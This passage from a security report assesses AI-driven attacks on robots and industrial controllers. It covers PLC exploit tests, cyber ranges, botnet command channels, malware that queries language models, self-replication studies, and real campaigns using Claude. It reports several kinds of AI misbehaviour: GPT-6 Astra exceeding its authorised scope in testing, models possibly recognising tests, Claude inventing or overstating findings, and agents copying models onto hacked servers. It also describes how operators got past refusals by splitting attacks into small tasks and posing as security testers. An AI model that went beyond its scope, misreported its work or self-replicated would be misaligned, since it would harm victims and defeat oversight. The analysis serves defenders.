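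The improvement is large, but one test without failures is limited evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model that shows no failures in a test may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because it may recognise that it is being tested. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent testers saw Astra go beyond its authorised scope. The supply-chain attacks in the title target a product through something it depends on, such as open-source code that somebody else maintains.

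This matters for robots because access to one device can lead to access to a whole fleet. In the CAI study, the human operator had to step in when tests of a single robot began to reach the manufacturer's cloud backend. An agent with less supervision might accidentally take control of strangers' machines. Training a model to stay within its scope reduces that risk, but it does little against a criminal who tells the model that the whole fleet is in scope. To stop that person, the model has to refuse or someone has to block its use.

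### What carries over to robots

Many robots run Linux, so the 948 kernel exploits look directly relevant. They would matter most on a well-designed robot, where the programs that accept outside data have few rights and an attacker needs a further step to get root access. Attackers didn't need that step on several of the robots described earlier. UniPwn's commands and those that Shark vacuums accepted from the cloud already ran as root.

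An exploit that works on one Linux machine will often fail on another. Many robots use ARM processors, like those in phones, which need different machine code from most PCs and servers. The kernel's version and settings also affect where it keeps its data in memory, and the robot's maker may have left the flawed code out of the kernel. An agent would have to adapt its exploit to each model of robot and test it there. GPT-6 Cyber has improved most visibly at this kind of work, and it cost about $1,280 per exploited flaw in the Linux run, so the cost of using the model would probably not be the main obstacle. But running hundreds of copies of a PC in software is much easier than making hundreds of attempts on a robot that someone may have to restart by hand.

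Old kernels lack recent defences and may contain flaws that developers fixed years ago, so an agent may not need a zero-day. In one FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol built an exploit chain from a published fix. It noticed that developers had corrected a fault in the source code 55 minutes before the test began, worked out what the fault was, and completed the chain about four hours later. The corrected version came out only after four days. On a robot that seldom gets updates, the same approach could work for much longer. But old kernels won't contain flaws in recently written code, so some of the newest exploits wouldn't work on them.

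The small computers that control motors and sensors often run real-time systems, which must respond within a fixed time and may consist of a single program. Many have no user accounts and few memory defences, so an exploit might be simpler to build once an agent has found a flaw. Finding and testing a flaw is probably harder, because there is less public code to study and a failed attempt may just stop the motor. The published results include no success rate for such systems. An attacker may not need to exploit these small computers, because root access to the robot's main computer is often enough to send them different commands.

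Zero Energy is less directly relevant. Robots in factories, warehouses and hospitals often sit inside company networks, and a robot maker's own network may lead to the servers that send updates to its whole fleet. An agent that can cross a defended office network could get close to the robots or the update servers without studying the robots first. It would still have to get through the cloud services that most companies use, which Zero Energy did not include.

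## Tests of AI on industrial control equipment

Much of the evidence on the fifth step, causing a physical effect, comes from industrial equipment. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen announced that AI models had moved real equipment in its laboratory. Other researchers have tested parts of such an attack, including an exploit for a PLC, an attack on a simulated industrial site, and written attack plans. These results are relevant to robots because robots contain similar small computers and often accept commands just as readily.

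### How a PLC takes orders

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and uses the readings to control equipment such as circuit breakers and gas valves, according to AFCEA, a US defence technology association. Many times a second, it reads the sensors, runs its program on the readings and sets its outputs. For example, a PLC at a water tank might start a pump when the water level falls below a stored limit.

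An engineer can send the PLC messages to start the pump, change the stored limit or load a new program. An attacker who can send the same messages can do the same things without exploiting a coding mistake, because the PLC is designed to accept them.

Many industrial protocols, the message formats that PLCs and control stations share, cannot verify who sent a command. Modbus, one of the most common, dates from 1979, and its basic version has no field for a password or signature. A PLC that receives a valid Modbus command normally carries it out. This made more sense when a plant's controllers were wired separately from other networks. Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) note in *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* that industrial systems long relied on isolation for security. Many companies have since connected their plants to office networks or the internet but kept the old protocols,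 partly because controllers stay in use for decades and replacing one can mean stopping production. Newer protocols can require proof of identity, but only if the equipment supports it and someone turns it on.

### Eight scenarios in Booz Allen's laboratory

Booz Allen tested AI models in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory for operational technology (OT), meaning controllers and the machinery they run. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

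Accounts differ on what the figure of just over 16 minutes covers. According to Townsend, it is the time the models took to get from a compromise of the network's perimeter to the industrial control network. This excludes the manipulation of equipment and, apparently, the initial breach of the perimeter. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) includes the manipulation of equipment in the same 16 minutes. On either account, a security team that takes an hour to investigate an alarm would be too late.

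Eight scenarios are too few to show that the models would nearly always succeed. A system that fails in one scenario out of four would still succeed in all eight about 10% of the time. A working plant also has operators, who may notice a pump behaving oddly and switch to manual control.

The result is good evidence that AI can reach industrial controllers and use them. It doesn't show that AI can find zero-days in their firmware, because an attacker on a control network often needs only ordinary commands. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its report on a separate set of tests, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), found that a leading model could carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself, and called for faster work on AI for both attack and defence.

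### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is AISI's cyber range for industrial control systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes it as a seven-step attack in which an agent has to get through ordinary computers before it reaches the control system. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview both got stuck on those computers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that Mythos's failure doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

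A newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI did not report where the other seven attempts stopped, so it is unclear how much trouble the control system itself caused.

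The range was also easier than a real site in some ways. Experts had placed flaws in the simulated network and arranged them into a sequence of steps, and the agent started with network access. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* confirmed that its ranges still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Cooling Tower is therefore evidence that an agent can complete a long industrial attack, but not that it can discover new firmware flaws or damage real machinery.

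The May result is probably out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since solved Zero Energy, which has much better defences but is a company network, not an industrial one. If ordinary computers were the main obstacle in Cooling Tower, the best current models should complete it more often.

### Attack plans for power and water systems

The security company Frenos tested whether AI could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to achieve a given objective.

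Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among the models that anyone can download, the best non-American one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 250, so chance can't explain such large gaps.

It is odd that supposedly frontier models did much worse than the top three, and slightly worse than a freely available one. Sabin does not explain why. The models may have refused some requests, in which case their scores partly measure their safeguards, but outsiders can't check this because Frenos did not name any of the models. Frenos also used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one could have improved the scores.

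These tests measured planning, so the models did not have to send a command, find a zero-day or move any equipment. A plan that looks sound can fail if a controller behaves differently from its manual. Sabin's article doesn't explain how Frenos judged whether a plan would work, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 90% figure is.

Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told reporters that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only about half the tasks that required it to avoid detection. Stealth may also be harder in a plant than in an office, because unexpected messages can disrupt industrial equipment even when the attack fails.

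### One exploit on one PLC

Researchers at Forescout, a company that sells security for connected devices, used Claude to help them run their own code inside a PLC, which is harder than sending it ordinary commands. Jones (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, that Claude could help hackers target PLCs used by water utilities and other industries, though the test involved only one PLC and no water system.

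Forescout had found the flaw in earlier research, and it has a CVE number from 2021, so it was not a zero-day. It is a memory error in a file-transfer service, and an attacker can trigger it without logging in. The researchers already had a working exploit for one PLC made by WAGO. They wanted to adapt it to a similar model, which keeps its functions and data in different places in memory. They gave Claude Code the old exploit, the second model's firmware, analysis tools and a physical PLC to test on.

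The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, which managed to crash the PLC, although in one session it misread the firmware and produced an exploit that did not work. Making the PLC run chosen code took much longer. Claude tested wrong ideas, studied unrelated code and repeatedly reached the limit on how much text it could hold at once. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a higher limit. They told it to ask for help when it was unsure, showed it where the attacker's data entered the PLC's memory, and worked with it to convert particular parts of the machine code into a readable form.

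Claude provided the key diagnosis. It found that the PLC crashed at the same point no matter what code the exploit carried, then worked out that the PLC was erasing this code before it could run. It also found a way to prevent that. Twelve minutes after getting harmless code to run, Claude had two programs that made the PLC send messages over the network.

This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage, excluding the researchers' work. Forescout acknowledges that, for now, the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. This is at most the middle degree on the autonomy scale used earlier, because Claude ran tools and followed leads but would probably have failed without expert help.

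The researchers then asked Claude to develop a command channel on the PLC. One of Claude's test programs wrote to the device's permanent storage, and the PLC never worked again. That might satisfy an attacker who only wants to break controllers, but one who wants to control them would have to buy another PLC and start again. This would be a much bigger setback with a humanoid robot.

Claude's first search also found a different suspected memory error, which may be a previously unknown flaw. The researchers set it aside for later, so it remains unconfirmed.

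The study probably understates what the best current models can do, because Opus 4.6 was far worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits in the Firefox test. A stronger model might have needed fewer hints, but it would still have had no debugger on the PLC to show what its code was doing, and it could have destroyed the device just as easily.

Forescout says an exploit can give an attacker more control over a PLC than the ordinary commands that PLCs accept anyway. In earlier research, the company used the same flaw in a scenario in which an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge. That took a lot of expertise, and most attackers still have easier ways to cause trouble.

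### Access to equipment and skilled control

The table separates the ability to reach or use a controller from evidence of a zero-day, and gives the physical result of each test.

| Test | What the AI did | Evidence of a zero-day | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | Crossed a network and operated equipment | Not established | Equipment moved in a laboratory |
| Cooling Tower | Completed an attack on a simulated industrial site | None; experts placed the flaws | None outside the simulation |
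| Frenos | Wrote attack plans | None | None |
| Forescout | Helped adapt an exploit for a known flaw | One suspected new flaw, unconfirmed | No machinery moved; one PLC destroyed by accident |

Moving equipment is much easier than causing a particular kind of damage. To overfill a tank, for example, an attacker has to know which output opens the inlet valve, how quickly the tank fills, which alarm will alert the operators and whether a separate safety device will stop the pump. Reading a PLC's memory may reveal little of this, because much of it consists of numbers with no description of what they represent. The attacker then has to keep the process going wrong for long enough to cause the damage.

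Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that real attackers who reach machinery differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it. It quotes researchers at the security company Kaspersky, who call many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy". But an attacker can cause disruption with very little understanding. In an attack on a food plant, the intruder locked the operators out by changing the central controller's credentials, and that may be all it takes to stop production.

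AI might supply some of the missing knowledge. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older report from a Georgetown University research centre, argued that machine-learning models of an industrial process would help skilled attackers but not less sophisticated ones. Today's language models can also read manuals and explain how a plant works, so they could help both groups. The Frenos results are some evidence for this, though only at the planning stage.

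An agent also has only the plant's data to work from. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* relays an Anthropic official's point that a model has "no eyes, no ears, and no hands" inside the plant. If a worker has closed a valve by hand and no sensor reports it, the agent will have no record of the change, and its next command could have no effect or an unintended one.

### What is different about a robot

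Like Modbus, the open internal channel on Unitree's G1 EDU robot and the open message system on MiR's warehouse robots accepted orders from anyone who could reach them. The small computers that drive a robot's motors resemble PLCs, so an agent that tried to run new code on them would probably face the problems Claude had with the WAGO controller, including the risk of wrecking the hardware.

The most obvious difference between industrial equipment and walking robots is balance. A pump that receives no new commands for ten seconds usually keeps running, but a walking robot has to adjust its legs many times a second or it will fall. Language models are too slow to make these adjustments directly, so an attacker would do better to leave the robot's own walking program running and send it simple commands, as the owner's app does.

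That could make a robot's basic movements easier to control than a plant's equipment. A command to walk forward has an obvious meaning and should work much the same way on every robot of the same model. Two water plants with identical PLCs may use them for different jobs, so an attacker has to learn each plant separately.

More ambitious tasks are harder because people, pets and furniture move around a robot, while a plant's pipes and tanks stay where they are. The robot's camera gives the agent a better view than it would have in most plants, but the agent must interpret the pictures and respond before the scene changes. Batteries also limit the attacker. An intruder may have weeks to study a plant that runs day and night, but a walking robot usually lasts a few hours at most on a charge and may be switched off for much of the day. Some robots also have a separate safety controller that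 can limit speed or cut power to the motors, much as safety interlocks protect machinery in a plant.

In the CAI study, an AI agent got into the HOBOT window cleaner and made it move. A human operator guided the agent, and it did not have to accomplish anything with the robot. The simulated factory that Somma and colleagues built included a robot arm, but the agents' task ended when the agents read a message. Neither test shows whether an agent could break into a walking robot and then make it carry out a physical task, such as going to a particular room.

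## How thousands of hacked devices are commanded, and whether AI can do it

Criminals have commanded fleets of hacked cameras, routers and TV boxes for about ten years, and two recent botnets each had more than a million devices. The fourth step of the attack, commanding many devices, is therefore possible without AI. But most botnets carry out very simple orders, and getting thousands of robots to act together would take much more than that.

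### Where a hacked device gets its orders

Home routers block most incoming connections, so a hacked device usually starts the connection itself and fetches its commands. Attackers have three well-known designs for this.

The simplest way to command hacked devices is through one central server. The malware contains the server's domain name, and every device checks in regularly, so the attacker can change one order and reach the whole fleet within minutes. Defenders can cut off the fleet just as quickly if they seize the server or the domain name. A large fleet is also hard to hide. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that the Kimwolf botnet's command domain ranked second in Cloudflare's list of the world's most popular domains on 24 October 2025 and overtook Google a week later.

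In a peer-to-peer design, each hacked device knows the addresses of a few others and passes orders to them, so there is no central server to seize. But orders travel more slowly, and devices behind home routers are hard for the others to reach. Researchers can also join the network with their own device, collect the addresses of the machines it connects to, and ask internet providers to block those addresses.

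The attacker can also hide the orders in an ordinary cloud service, such as a chat or file-sharing site, which a company can't easily block if its staff use it. But the provider can close the attacker's account, and defenders can look for devices that behave oddly. This method suits office computers better than robots, because a robot vacuum has no obvious reason to contact a chat service.

Attackers can combine these designs. After several disruptions, Kimwolf's operators adopted the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on a blockchain, according to Digital Watch's *New Kimwolf Android botnet linked to a record-breaking DDoS attacks*. Domain registrars can't give investigators control of an entry in that directory, but investigators can still seize the servers the entry points to, and network operators can block the lookups.

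An attacker with a credential that works across a whole fleet, as in the Shark and DJI Romo cases, doesn't need a separate command channel.

### What botnets show about holding a fleet

In 2016 the Mirai botnet spread through home routers, air-quality monitors and surveillance cameras. It got in with factory-set passwords, so its creators didn't need a previously unknown flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced its growth to a peak of 600,000 devices. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. Starting from a single device, that would take 16 doublings, or one about every 75 minutes. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, the hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than one terabit per second, the largest publicly known at the time.

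The largest device botnets of 2025 and 2026 are two to three times as big. Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and infected devices such as video recorders, web cameras and routers. In October 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf (Krebs on Security, 2026), which had infected about 1.8 million Android TVs, set-top boxes and tablets by December 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). All these counts are rough. Akamai, which helped investigators, estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf together include one to four million devices.

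Kimwolf reached devices that a home router should have protected. CyberScoop reports that its operators abused residential proxy services, which rent out people's home internet connections so that customers' traffic seems to come from those homes. The operators found that they could also use these connections to reach other devices in the same home. The security firm Synthient published the weakness on 2 January 2026, when Kimwolf had already been spreading for more than two months. It is unclear whether the proxy companies or device makers knew about the weakness before then. If none of them did, it was a zero-day. It seems to have been a failure to block local traffic rather than a subtle mistake in firmware.

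Google and other experts concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had shipped more than 1.3 million TV boxes with malware for a botnet called XCPE already installed, so the botnet's operators didn't have to break in, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) describes the way in as a firmware backdoor. A dishonest robot maker, or anyone who took over a robot maker's update system, could build a botnet of robots in the same way.

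Authorities disrupted these botnets by attacking the command channel. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two similar botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The four botnets together had more than three million devices. Officials seized domains and virtual servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Google used legal action to take down XCPE's domains and servers in November. Earlier, Chinese state-sponsored hackers tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting their botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

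Seizing a server cuts devices off but doesn't repair them, so other criminals can take them over. Krebs on Security found that several newer botnets had copied Kimwolf's method and were competing for the same devices. In February 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Kimwolf variant with a function its developers had added in response to takedowns in December. Attacks also continued after the March operation, as shown in The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026), which covers the third quarter of 2026. Woollacott's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026) reported in September that police action had had some effect but that larger botnets and hijacked cloud servers had made attacks more intense.

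Running such a fleet may not take exceptional resources. Krebs on Security reports that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in May 2026 on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf. Its sources said the other main suspect was 15.

An attacker who takes control of robots might not need to hold them for long. Botnet operators rent out their devices and lose income when the command channel goes down, but someone who wants a single physical act needs the channel only until the robots receive the order. The March operation came about five months after Kimwolf started, which would be far too late to prevent such an act.

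### Malware that queries a language model

Botnet malware normally follows fixed instructions. Since 2025 researchers have found malware that gets some of its instructions from a language model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The program sends a written request to an openly available model on Hugging Face, receives Windows commands for collecting documents and system information, and runs them without checking them. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The attackers had written the requests in advance, so a stored list of commands could have done most of what the model did.

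Google also found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. PROMPTFLUX could not break into a device or network, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

A Windows program called CLOSEDQUORUM gives the model more control. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), a study from the security company Cisco Talos, reports that the program lets up to four commercial models vote on its next action. The models choose from a short list, which includes stealing passwords and keeping the program running after a restart. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's model breaks ties, and that if every model fails to answer, the program waits and tries again. One listed action, "move", was presumably meant for spreading to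 other machines, but it had no working code behind it.

CLOSEDQUORUM has no command server for police to seize, but it depends on AI providers, which can refuse or limit its requests or close the account. Talos recommends looking for combinations of behaviour, such as a program that both contacts several AI providers and reads stored passwords. The public copy contained dummy account keys, so Fetterman never saw a complete run. There is no confirmation that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack.

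Such malware still seems rare. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) examined 405 samples that involved AI in some way, including some that only used an AI brand as bait. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks, McBroom's employer. The rest, about 97%, existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. This is good evidence about office computers but little evidence about cameras, TV boxes or robots, which seldom run that kind of protection.

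Having every hacked device query a model would also be a poor way to run a large fleet. If 100,000 devices each sent one request a minute, they would send 144 million a day, which any provider would notice. Instead, one agent on a server could write commands for simple programs on the devices. It would do the work of a botnet's human operator, such as changing the malware after a takedown. Kimwolf's developers took at most about two months to make such a change, and an agent could probably do it much faster.

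Attackers who use a commercial model for this work risk exposing their operation to the model's provider. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script for its command channel, and the script contained the channel's domain and encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

### Tests of models that copy themselves

An attacker could avoid commercial providers by running an openly available model on hacked machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could set this up. The agent had to break into a web application, find a login for the server behind it, copy a model and its harness to the server, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

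| Model | What it copied | Successes, without refusals | Successes, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

Claude and GPT installed copies of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They could not copy themselves because their developers keep the models on their own servers. The results without refusals are the better guide to ability, since an attacker can reword a request until the model accepts it. Progress was quick. Claude Opus 4, which scored 6%, was released in May 2025, only nine months before Opus 4.6.

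Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third, each time starting from a saved copy that worked. With one try per machine, the chance of completing all three steps is 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain across servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, but this was a single run, so its success rate is unknown.

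The targets were easy. Each had one simple planted flaw and no defences, the agent knew which machine to attack, and the web application exposed a server login, which real applications rarely do. Every target also had a graphics processor (GPU) powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues cite an earlier, even easier test from 2025, in which an older Qwen model had direct access to the target and copied itself in 70% of attempts.

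Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built something closer to a real worm for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released it from one machine into an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and small connected devices, and let it run for a week without human help. The worm used an openly available model from 2025 to look for each machine's weakness and write an attack to fit it. Over 15 runs, it gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network.

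Individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. In about two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in the code or commands. The worm still did well overall because different copies kept trying the same machines. After reading public advisories, it also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose flaws were disclosed after the model's training ended.

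This network was also artificial. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or active defenders. The researchers wrote much of the copying procedure into the harness because the model made too many mistakes without it. In the main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a hacked GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

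The AI worm's main advantage over Mirai is its variety of attacks, but it spreads far more slowly. It reached about 20 machines in a week, while Mirai infected nearly 65,000 in less than a day. Variety would help little against a fleet of robots, which all have the same flaws. An attacker would do better to have an agent build one exploit in advance and spread it with a worm that contains no AI.

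### Why a small device can't host the agent

Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They take up 54 GB of memory at two bytes each, or 13.5 GB when compressed to a quarter of that size. A robot vacuum typically has about 1 GB of memory or less. Some research robots carry a more powerful computer that can run small models, but these would be much weaker than the models in the tests, and running one would slow the robot's own programs and drain its battery.

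The agent therefore has to run on another machine and stay in contact with the devices. In Guan and colleagues' worm, copies on small devices sent queries to machines with GPUs, and if one of those machines failed, the queries went to another. If defenders cut off every machine with a GPU, the copies on small devices would have no model to query, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that disabling any subset of the hacked machines would not stop the worm.

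Defenders can cut the link between the agent and the hacked devices in several places. A home router or internet provider can block the connection, a hosting company can shut down the server, and an AI provider can close the account. After that, the agent can't see what the devices are doing or give them new orders. But a small program already on a device can still carry out stored instructions, including ones set to run at a certain time.

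### When an outbreak grows

A worm like UniBLEed's grows only if each hacked device infects more than one other on average. That average is the number of vulnerable devices each one meets multiplied by the attack's success rate. If each hacked device meets four vulnerable ones and the attack succeeds 20% of the time, it infects 0.8 others on average. Each generation is then smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out after an average of five devices in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If the attack succeeds 50% of the time, each device infects two others on average, and the tenth generation has about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, devices.

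| Situation | Vulnerable devices met | Success rate | New infections per device | Average size of tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable exploit | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Better exploit | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Better exploit, short radio range | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Better exploit, 60% of devices patched | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A worm that spreads over Bluetooth needs another robot within range, and a hacked home robot may never come near one. A warehouse robot may pass dozens a day, but the outbreak still ends once every robot in the building is infected, unless one of them travels to another site or the worm can also spread over the internet.

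Patching can stop an outbreak without reaching every device. If each hacked device would infect two others, patching just over half the fleet brings that number below one. If each would infect ten, more than 90% of the fleet would need the patch.

If the worm can try each device three times, an exploit that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 49% chance of infecting the device (1 − 0.8³). The outbreak in the first row would then nearly double with each generation instead of dying out. An agent that raised the exploit's success rate from 20% to 50% would have about the same effect. When each device infects two others on average, an outbreak that begins with one device still has about a 9% chance of dying out by chance, if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

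The calculation assumes that each infected device keeps reaching new vulnerable ones, so it overstates growth once much of the fleet is infected. It doesn't apply to an attack through the maker's cloud backend, which can reach every connected robot at once.

### Flooding a website and directing robots

A botnet operator floods a website by sending every device the same order, with a target, a start time and a duration. The devices don't need data about their surroundings or each other, and it hardly matters if a tenth of them fail.

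The Justice Department counted more than 25,000 Kimwolf attack commands in all, while The Hacker News reported an estimate of 1.7 billion in three days of November 2025. The second figure may be so much larger because it counts every copy of a command sent to a device. If so, and if each command went to all 1.8 million devices, there would be only about 940 different commands.

Some attacks on robots could be simple to coordinate. An attacker who only wants to disable a fleet, or make every walking robot of one model fall over, can send every machine the same order to stop, restart or erase its firmware. Internet clocks are accurate enough for thousands of robots to carry out the order within the same second, and the attack needs no other coordination.

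Making robots do something useful together is much harder, because each one needs separate orders based on what its own sensors detect. An agent making one decision every five seconds for each of 1,000 robots would need 200 model calls a second. At one cent per call, that would cost $7,200 an hour. Two robots carrying something together would also need much finer timing than a shared clock provides, since each has to react to the other's movements.

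The robots' own software could take over some of this work. Many vacuum cleaners have a map of the home and can go to a named room, so an agent could read each map once and send one order per robot. A language model could probably do that for thousands of homes in an afternoon, which a human operator could not. This may be AI's most useful contribution to commanding a fleet, but none of the malware or worm tests described here involved directing a physical machine.

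## What AI has done in real attacks

Attackers rarely reveal how they used AI, so the most detailed evidence comes from companies that sell the models and can see what their users asked for. Other investigators have to infer AI use from an attacker's code or files.

### A spying campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

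The group's harness split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before Claude used an exploit or took data away.

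Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It doesn't show how it calculated the percentage, but it gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. Time is a poor measure of importance, because a person who rejects a false result in two minutes can save hours of wasted work.

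The operators needed these checks because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If the campaign would have failed without the checks, it reached only the middle degree of autonomy.

The flaw in the first example let an attacker make a web server send requests on their behalf. Anthropic doesn't say whether it was a zero-day. The group relied mostly on free, widely used security tools, and Anthropic describes no attack on device firmware.

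Some security researchers doubted this account when it appeared. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that investigators usually share, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so outsiders couldn't check its account. The company also used the case to argue that Claude is crucial for defence. These are good reasons to treat the 80 to 90% figure with caution. The general pattern is more credible, because other investigators have since found evidence of similar attacks in files that attackers left behind.

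### Zero-days in web software

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first time it had found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. The exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication by using an exception that the developer had written into the code. Attackers still needed a valid username and password, so the exploit was only one step in an attack.

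Google inferred that the criminals had used AI from the exploit's code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It had no record of their conversations with a model, and it doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini. The code is fairly good evidence that AI helped write it and weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, although Google has high confidence that AI helped with both. Google doesn't explain how the criminals divided the work with the model.

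Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, which may have stopped the campaign before it began. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably also interfered with the exploit, and a patch is now available.

A lone French-speaking activist had more success. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how this person used Claude that spring to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid login and worked on at least four victims' sites. Over the whole campaign, the activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether Claude or the activist first noticed the WordPress flaw.

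### More than 600 firewalls with weak passwords

The published AI-assisted attack that broke into the most devices did not need a flaw in their software. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker, or a very small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls run their own firmware and filter traffic between a company's network and the internet. These had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second identity check.

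AI wrote tools to search for devices and decode the settings stolen from them. It also planned how to move from each firewall into the network behind it. In one case, the attacker gave a model a complete map of a victim's network and asked for a plan to reach more machines. A person still ran the operation, and AWS rates that person's own technical skill as low to medium.

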